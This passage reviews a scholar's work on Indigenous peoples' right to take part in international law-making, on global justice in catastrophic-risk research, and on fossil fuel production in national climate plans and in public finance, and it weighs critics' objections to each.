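One of Jones's case studies is the Local Communities and Indigenous Peoples Platform, a UNFCCC body for sharing knowledge and helping Indigenous peoples engage with climate policy. Governments agreed to create it at the 2015 Paris conference. Indigenous representatives hold half the seats on the working group that runs it, which is unusually equal for a UN body. But the Platform does not negotiate climate agreements, so it also fits the pattern of generous access to bodies with little power.

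Several states and the conference of UNFCCC members have said that the Declaration requires Indigenous participation in the Platform. Jones takes this as a sign that states are beginning to accept participation "as required by law".

Nicholson, an international lawyer at Flinders University in Australia, thinks Jones reads too much into these statements. Article 41 plainly calls for participation, so a government that says the Declaration requires it may only be describing the text, without believing that the text binds anyone. Jones noticed this problem in Australia's case, and says in a footnote that Australia does not regard the Declaration as binding, so its statement is unlikely to count as *opinio juris*. Nicholson replies that the same doubt applies to any government that refers only to the Declaration and not to binding law.

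Nicholson is right about this. Jones can fairly answer that she called the customary rule only arguable, and he accepts that she has clear instances of *opinio juris* elsewhere. But the Platform would be a good example of *opinio juris* only if states had said that they had a legal duty to include Indigenous peoples, or that leaving them out would break the law.

The Platform's name is also a problem because it groups Indigenous peoples with local communities, to whom the Declaration gives no right of self-determination. In a paper for a UN expert meeting, Ole Kaunga urged climate and biodiversity bodies to distinguish clearly between the two in every decision and report. If governments admit both groups on the same terms, it is harder to argue that they are recognising a right that only Indigenous peoples hold.

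### Trade, investment and the "illusion of inclusion"

Nicholson's other objection is that state practice, the first element of custom, may not be general enough to create a rule. Jones's examples come from human rights, the environment, development and regional government. She herself says that states have mostly kept Indigenous peoples out of economic law-making, including at the World Trade Organization, and that trade and investment treaties are the only ones that have consistently achieved their aims. States may be willing to include Indigenous peoples in some settings while keeping their freedom to exclude them in others.

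Jones could defend the rule more easily if she limited it to the fields where the practice exists, but it would then leave out the decisions she considers most effective. Nicholson calls his criticisms "ultimately just quibbles" because she claims only that the rule arguably exists. He thinks she has proved beyond doubt that there is at least a body of soft law, meaning standards that influence states without binding them.

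He would have liked to hear more about why the difference matters, since police can't enforce either kind. Jones's definition of domination suggests an answer. An organisation that listens only by choice can stop listening, so it keeps its power to interfere arbitrarily. A legal duty to listen would take away some of that power, even if it were poorly enforced. But the definition requires only that a body *consider* the views of those affected. An organisation could consider Indigenous representatives' views, overrule them every time and still meet that standard. The argument therefore supports a right to be heard much better than it supports the "full and effective participation" that Jones presents as the ideal.

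Jones shares the worry behind this. She asks whether participation creates what the scholar Jeff Corntassel calls an "illusion of inclusion", making international institutions look legitimate while governments and companies go on taking land and wealth from Indigenous peoples. She also warns that officials who praise Indigenous knowledge assume everyone wants the same thing, when the interests of states and Indigenous peoples may be directly opposed. In Jones's view, none of this disproves the legal right or means that participation is not worth pursuing.

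One larger change she raises is a category of membership for Indigenous peoples in the UN General Assembly, which would bring them nearer to what Deskaheh asked of the League. Governments have struggled to agree even on much smaller changes. When Jones finished the book, talks on giving Indigenous peoples a UN status separate from that of NGOs had stalled, and states were still deeply divided.

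## Global justice, catastrophic risk and the phase-out of fossil fuels

While turning her thesis into a book, Jones also wrote about global justice. In *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, Jones (2023) argues that researchers who leave out global justice misunderstand global catastrophic risks. The essay is a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, an introduction to the field. It starts from an idea that Martin Rees, one of the book's editors, did much to spread.

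### Error, terror and the systems around them

In *Our Final Century*, Rees warned that individuals or small groups with advanced technology might soon be able to cause disasters that once only governments could. He distinguished "error", meaning accidents, from "terror", meaning malicious acts. A virus that scientists altered to study pandemics might accidentally escape from the laboratory, or programmers might give a superintelligent machine a goal that leads it to wipe out humanity. For terror, Rees had in mind groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect of the 1990s. He predicted that thousands or even millions of people could one day make bioweapons, because the same equipment is used in medicine and farming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction between error and terror in 2002, and Toby Ord still used it in *The Precipice* in 2020.

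Jones thinks this work is valuable but incomplete. People act within economic, legal and political systems that give them opportunities and incentives, and the proposed remedies would change those systems too. Rees considered whether only an oppressive police state, which he found deeply unpalatable, could keep dangerous technologies under control, and he discussed drugs or brain implants to "stabilise" disaffected people. Jones argues that nobody could carry out such ideas without transforming society, so a researcher who studies only the lone attacker leaves out much of the subject.

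Other researchers had already begun to widen the study of catastrophic risk. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) separated a hazard from people's vulnerability and exposure to it. For example, a crop disease is a hazard, reliance on a single crop is a vulnerability, and the number of people who eat that crop affects the exposure. Kreienkamp and Pegram (2020) distinguished disasters that are severe but fairly simple, such as an asteroid impact, from those that emerge from many connected systems, such as climate change. Jones builds on this work but says it still pays too little attention to whether the systems are fair.

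### The argument from climate change

Between 1751 and 2017, the United States produced about 25% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and the European Union and the United Kingdom another 22%. India, Africa and South America produced around 3% each. Jones cites an Oxfam estimate that the richest tenth of humanity caused 52% of emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the poorest half 7%. Poorer countries also tend to suffer more from warming and have less money to adapt.

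The two counts place responsibility on somewhat different people. A footnote in the chapter attributes about a fifth of the richest tenth's emissions to citizens of China and India. If countries paid according to their historical emissions, rich people in Delhi would pay little relative to their own emissions. Jones mostly argues in terms of countries, as negotiators do, although she also describes inequalities within them.

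Climate policy can itself be unfair. Governments have forced poor communities off their land to build hydroelectric dams, and support for ethanol fuel has raised food prices. Jones also identifies three sets of international rules that make it harder for poorer countries to act.

Investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government before an arbitration tribunal, and companies have used them to challenge environmental rules. A poor country that cannot afford the lawyers may drop a carbon tax or grant an oil permit it would rather refuse. Jones points to proposals to amend these treaties or withdraw from them.

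Debt leaves governments with less to spend. By 2018 developing countries were spending an average of more than 10% of their revenue on repayments, and some were spending up to 70%. After a climate disaster they often have to borrow again to rebuild. Jones mentions debt cancellation and debt swaps, in which a creditor forgives debt in return for spending on climate action.

She puts developing countries' debt at 170% of GDP in 2019 and at more than $8 trillion, but these figures cannot describe the same debt. If they did, the countries' combined GDP would be under $5 trillion, when China's alone was about $14 trillion. The percentage probably includes what companies and households owe domestic lenders. The mistake does not undermine her argument, which depends on the repayments.

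Patents and other intellectual property rights are the third barrier. They have reduced imports of solar technology into countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They also let countries that did much to cause climate change profit from selling the remedies. Jones compares proposals to waive these rights with the campaign to waive them for Covid-19 vaccines.

### Is climate change a "commons" problem?

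In a commons problem, many people damage something they share because each gets the full benefit of using it but bears only a small part of the harm. Ord describes climate change as the sum of small effects from everyone's choices. Jones objects that "everyone" hides who is responsible. She also notes that Rees urged developing countries to leapfrog to cleaner ways of living but did not mention rich countries' duty to help them.

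The omission matters, but it does not make the commons account false. A fishery with one trawler and forty canoes is still a commons. A researcher can accept both the commons account, which explains why every country is tempted to leave the cuts to others, and historical responsibility, which helps decide who should pay.

Jones is also inconsistent about one of her examples. She first reports that Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg call a risk "latent" when people do not know they are causing damage, and "commons" when they know and carry on. Her example of a commons risk is burning fossil fuels today, but she later says they class climate change as latent.

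Her practical argument is more persuasive. For decades the United States and others pressed all countries to cut emissions without offering poorer ones enough help, and poorer countries refused. Jones blames much of the deadlock on this and wants governments to avoid repeating the mistake with newer risks. But in her own history of the talks, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for industrialised countries, which became hard to defend as emissions in China, Brazil and elsewhere grew. In 2015 the Paris Agreement replaced that strict division with pledges from every country. Negotiators evidently cannot avoid arguing about fairness, but a fairer treaty would not necessarily cut emissions faster.

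The chapter relies on a single case, and its figures concern unequal harm rather than the chance that warming will kill a tenth of humanity. Jones calls for similar research on nuclear weapons, biological risks, volcanoes and AI, and points to existing work on AI and inequality and on access to pandemic vaccines. Her argument will not apply equally well to all of these. No country causes a volcanic eruption, so the only questions left are who is vulnerable and who pays. If someone deliberately releases an engineered virus, that person's motives and access to a laboratory matter a great deal.

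Jones concedes that there will always be a place for technical work on error and terror, and presents her approach as a complement to it. This position is easier to defend than her claim that studying any global catastrophic risk without considering global justice distorts our understanding of it.

### Extinction and climate justice

Jones finds too little about justice in research on catastrophe. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (2024), Alex McLaughlin, a political philosopher at the University of Exeter, asks instead why philosophers of climate justice say so little about extinction when climate activists mention it so often. The article is not a reply to Jones.

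McLaughlin's explanation is that these philosophers first decide how much warming justice permits and then divide up the cost of staying below that limit. Even an undemanding limit, such as one that forbids warming that would slow the fight against poverty, rules out outcomes far milder than extinction. If everyone did their duty, the worst cases would never arise. But governments have not done theirs, so McLaughlin asks what role extinction should play in a theory that accounts for this failure.

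One possibility is that extinction would be a separate wrong because humanity has a value of its own. McLaughlin doubts that this adds much to the duty to prevent enormous suffering, and worries that one culture's idea of what makes humanity valuable would be treated as universal. A second possibility draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that people need to expect a human future to find their own lives meaningful. McLaughlin sees some promise in this, but notes that climate anxiety has not made young people give up. McLaughlin prefers a third possibility, that the danger of catastrophe may help to justify protesters' actions against climate injustice.

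McLaughlin also gives a reason to take the worst cases seriously, which Jones's figures do not. Ord found it difficult to see how even 13°C of warming could directly threaten humanity's survival. McLaughlin answers that the danger is more likely to be indirect, because warming raises the risk of war, disease and the collapse of several social systems at once. McLaughlin does not claim that extinction is likely.

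The article also quotes Ord's warning that it would be a disaster if protecting humanity's future became a cause for one political side. This bears on Jones's proposals because debt cancellation and patent waivers would put off some people who would otherwise support better pandemic defences. Jones's earlier work in Parliament depended on cross-party support for much the same reason. Her best answer is that leaving fairness out also does political damage, as the climate talks showed.

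### Fossil fuels in national climate plans

The UN climate system usually counts emissions in the country that burns the fuel, so a country can meet its climate target while exporting large amounts of coal or oil. Decisions also need consensus, and big producers worked for years to keep extraction off the agenda. Jones and her colleagues at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) looked for a way around this in the plans that governments write themselves, which no other country can veto.

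Under the Paris Agreement, each country must submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC) every five years, with targets for the next five or ten years. It may also submit a long-term strategy, usually to mid-century. Neither document has to include how much fossil fuel the country plans to extract. In *Untapped ambition*, Verkuijl, Jones and Lazarus (2019) examined the first NDCs of 57 producers and found that only two, India and Nigeria, included measures to limit production.

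Jones, Muñoz Cabré, Georgia Piggot and Michael Lazarus repeated the exercise in *Tapping the potential of NDCs and LT-LEDS to address fossil fuel production* (2021). They searched 38 new or updated NDCs and 11 recent long-term strategies for words such as "coal", "extract" and "just transition", read the documents, and checked that each result concerned supply. They found fossil fuel production mentioned in 23 NDCs and eight strategies. Six more governments, counting the EU as one, now had measures to restrain it. Costa Rica had a moratorium on exploration and extraction, Denmark had cancelled all future licensing rounds, and France planned to end extraction by 2040. But 15 countries expected to continue or expand production.

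Two years later, a larger survey, *Connecting the dots* (Jones, Verkuijl and colleagues, 2023), covered all the plans submitted by March 2023. The last row of the table below comes from a count in IISD's *What NDCs 3.0 Are (and Aren’t) Saying About Fossil Fuel Production* (2025), which lists Jones as one of two participating experts.

| Producers' plans | Number read | Mention production | Limits or a decline | Explicit plans to continue or expand |
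|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round NDCs | 103 | Almost half | 2 | 12 |
| Second-round NDCs | 95 | 67% | 5 | 23 |
| Long-term strategies | 31 | Nearly 75% | 13 | 6 |
| Third-round NDCs, by 17 November 2025 | 40 | 31 | 3 | At least 3 |

A co-author summarised the 2023 results in Carbon Brief under the headline *Nearly half of recent climate pledges plan to keep extracting fossil fuels* (2023). The "nearly half" includes countries that only mention cutting leaks from their wells or protecting them from extreme weather. Even a government that meant to close its oil fields in 2040 would want to stop leaks until then. A safer figure is about a quarter, since 23 of the 95 NDCs contain explicit plans to continue or expand extraction.

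The criteria for the "limits or a decline" column are also loose. It includes Australia's long-term strategy, which forecasts that production will fall 35% by 2050 because of lower world demand, not government policy, and that coal and gas exports will continue beyond that date.

Governments committed to little in the third round. No country set a numerical target for reducing production. The United Kingdom promised only to consult on ending licences to explore for new fields, and China and Norway did not mention production. More than half of the 40 producers wrote about cutting emissions from extraction, which does not reduce the much larger emissions from burning the fuel.

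Jones and Yanguas Parra (2024) also published guidance for governments on how climate plans in this third round can cover the move away from extracting fossil fuels. By IISD's count, producing countries then wrote more about retraining workers and developing other industries, but hardly more about reducing extraction.

### The production gap

Jones contributed to a better-known series that compares governments' extraction plans with climate goals. SEI, IISD, ODI, Climate Analytics, CICERO and UNEP published the first edition, *The Production Gap*, in 2019. Its researchers added up official production plans, calculated the carbon dioxide the fuel would emit and compared the total with scenarios that limit warming. They found that governments planned to produce about 50% more fossil fuel in 2030 than a 2°C limit would allow, and 120% more than a 1.5°C limit would. The excess was largest for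 coal.

Jones and ten co-authors wrote the chapter on policies to close that gap, but she did not calculate the gap itself. As examples of such policies, The Production Gap's key messages cite full or partial bans on oil and gas exploration and extraction in Belize, Costa Rica, Denmark, France and New Zealand. CSER also lists her as an author of a chapter on government support for production. In another chapter, *The Critical Role of Transparency in Addressing the Production Gap* (Arond, van Asselt and colleagues, 2021), Jones and 14 co-authors called on governments and companies to publish comparable information about production and the support it receives.

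Broekhoff, Ghosh and Burton (2025) reported in *The Production Gap Report 2025* that governments still planned to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel in 2030 as would be consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and that the world was further off course than in 2023. Production may fall short of these plans, because if several exporters each expect to win the same customers, some of the fuel will stay in the ground. But the plans still influence which wells and pipelines companies build.

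### Public money for projects abroad

At IISD, Jones has also worked on international public finance, which consists of the loans, guarantees and aid that governments provide for projects in other countries. Much of it comes from export credit agencies, public bodies that help domestic companies sell abroad. Many oil and gas projects depend on these agencies because private lenders will not take the whole risk (IISD, 2024).

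In 2021, 34 countries and five public finance institutions signed the Clean Energy Transition Partnership. They promised to stop funding fossil fuels abroad by the end of 2022 and to prioritize clean energy. IISD's *Out With the Old, Slow With the New* (2024) estimated that full compliance could shift $28 billion a year.

In *Putting Promises Into Practice*, Jones and Mun (2023) reviewed the signatories' policies and found that almost none had yet increased support for clean energy. The signatories have done much better at cutting fossil fuel finance, which by 2024 had fallen by up to 78% from its level before the pledge, according to IISD. Friends of the Earth U.S. reports in *International Alliance Drives a 78% Drop in International Fossil Fuel Finance* that ten of the 17 high-income members had brought their policies fully into line with the pledge, but Germany was among those that had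 not.

Speaking for IISD, Jones said the fall "shows that collective action works". She is probably right that the pledge helped, since members changed their rules to meet it. But the before-and-after comparison does not show how much finance would have fallen anyway, or how many projects found other lenders. In *Progress of, and lessons from, the Clean Energy Transition Partnership*, Jones called the coalition "largely successful" and said it still had to increase clean energy finance and direct it to the places that need it most.

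The United States, the partnership's largest economy, has since withdrawn. In a Reuters report on IISD's *Holding Course, Missing Speed* (2025), Furness described the withdrawal as one of the threats to further progress.

In 2023, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada proposed an OECD rule to end export credits for oil and gas, which could have covered exporters outside the partnership, such as South Korea. The talks failed in January 2025, according to AFP's *Wealthy nations fail to agree curbs on fossil fuel finance* (2025). The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Australia and Switzerland have made a smaller commitment to be open about their energy export credits, Trade Treasury Payments reported.

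### Does restricting supply work?

Critics of these policies say that other producers will replace the lost supply. Suppose one country leaves 100 barrels of oil in the ground. The price rises a little, other countries pump perhaps 60 barrels more, and the world burns 40 fewer. The real proportion depends on how strongly producers and buyers respond to the price, but a country acting alone will usually reduce global oil use by less than it cuts its own production.

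Policies that reduce demand have the same weakness in reverse. If one country uses less oil, the price falls and others buy more. A government that restricts both supply and demand can partly cancel out these price effects, which is one reason to combine them. Jones and colleagues cite economists who found that supply limits can lower the total cost of meeting climate goals. Supply limits also prevent lock-in. An oil field is expensive to develop but fairly cheap to run, so once it exists, its owner has good reason to keep pumping even when prices fall.

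Cheap alternatives strengthen the case, because buyers facing a higher oil or gas price can switch to them. In the foreword to SEI, Climate Analytics and IISD's *The Production Gap Report 2025* (2025), the former UN climate chief Christiana Figueres notes that renewables supplied 92% of new power capacity in 2024. Renewables are less useful to airlines and chemical plants.

The objection about cost is harder to answer for poor producers. Kenya says in its latest climate plan that it will need significant compensation to leave its fossil fuels unexploited, and Nigeria describes in its own plan the difficulty of cutting emissions in an economy that depends on oil and gas. Jones's argument about justice has a practical use here, because if wealthy producers stop first and help pay for the others, more countries have a reason to join and fewer are left to replace the lost supply. Rich countries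 made a deal of this kind with South Africa, promising $8.5 billion to help it move away from coal. But the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, whose members support a managed end to production, had only 11 core members after the 2022 climate conference.

An advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice gave campaigners a legal argument in July 2025, though such opinions do not bind states by themselves. IISD presented it as reinforcing a duty to stop expanding fossil fuels. Figueres says, more carefully, that failing to rein in production and subsidies may be an internationally wrongful act.

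At the 2023 climate conference, governments agreed to transition away from fossil fuels "in a just, orderly and equitable manner", without saying when. Brazil's latest plan welcomes international work on schedules for this transition in which developed countries go first. Before the 2026 UN talks in Bonn, IISD still described the transition as a test of whether political momentum could produce practical progress.
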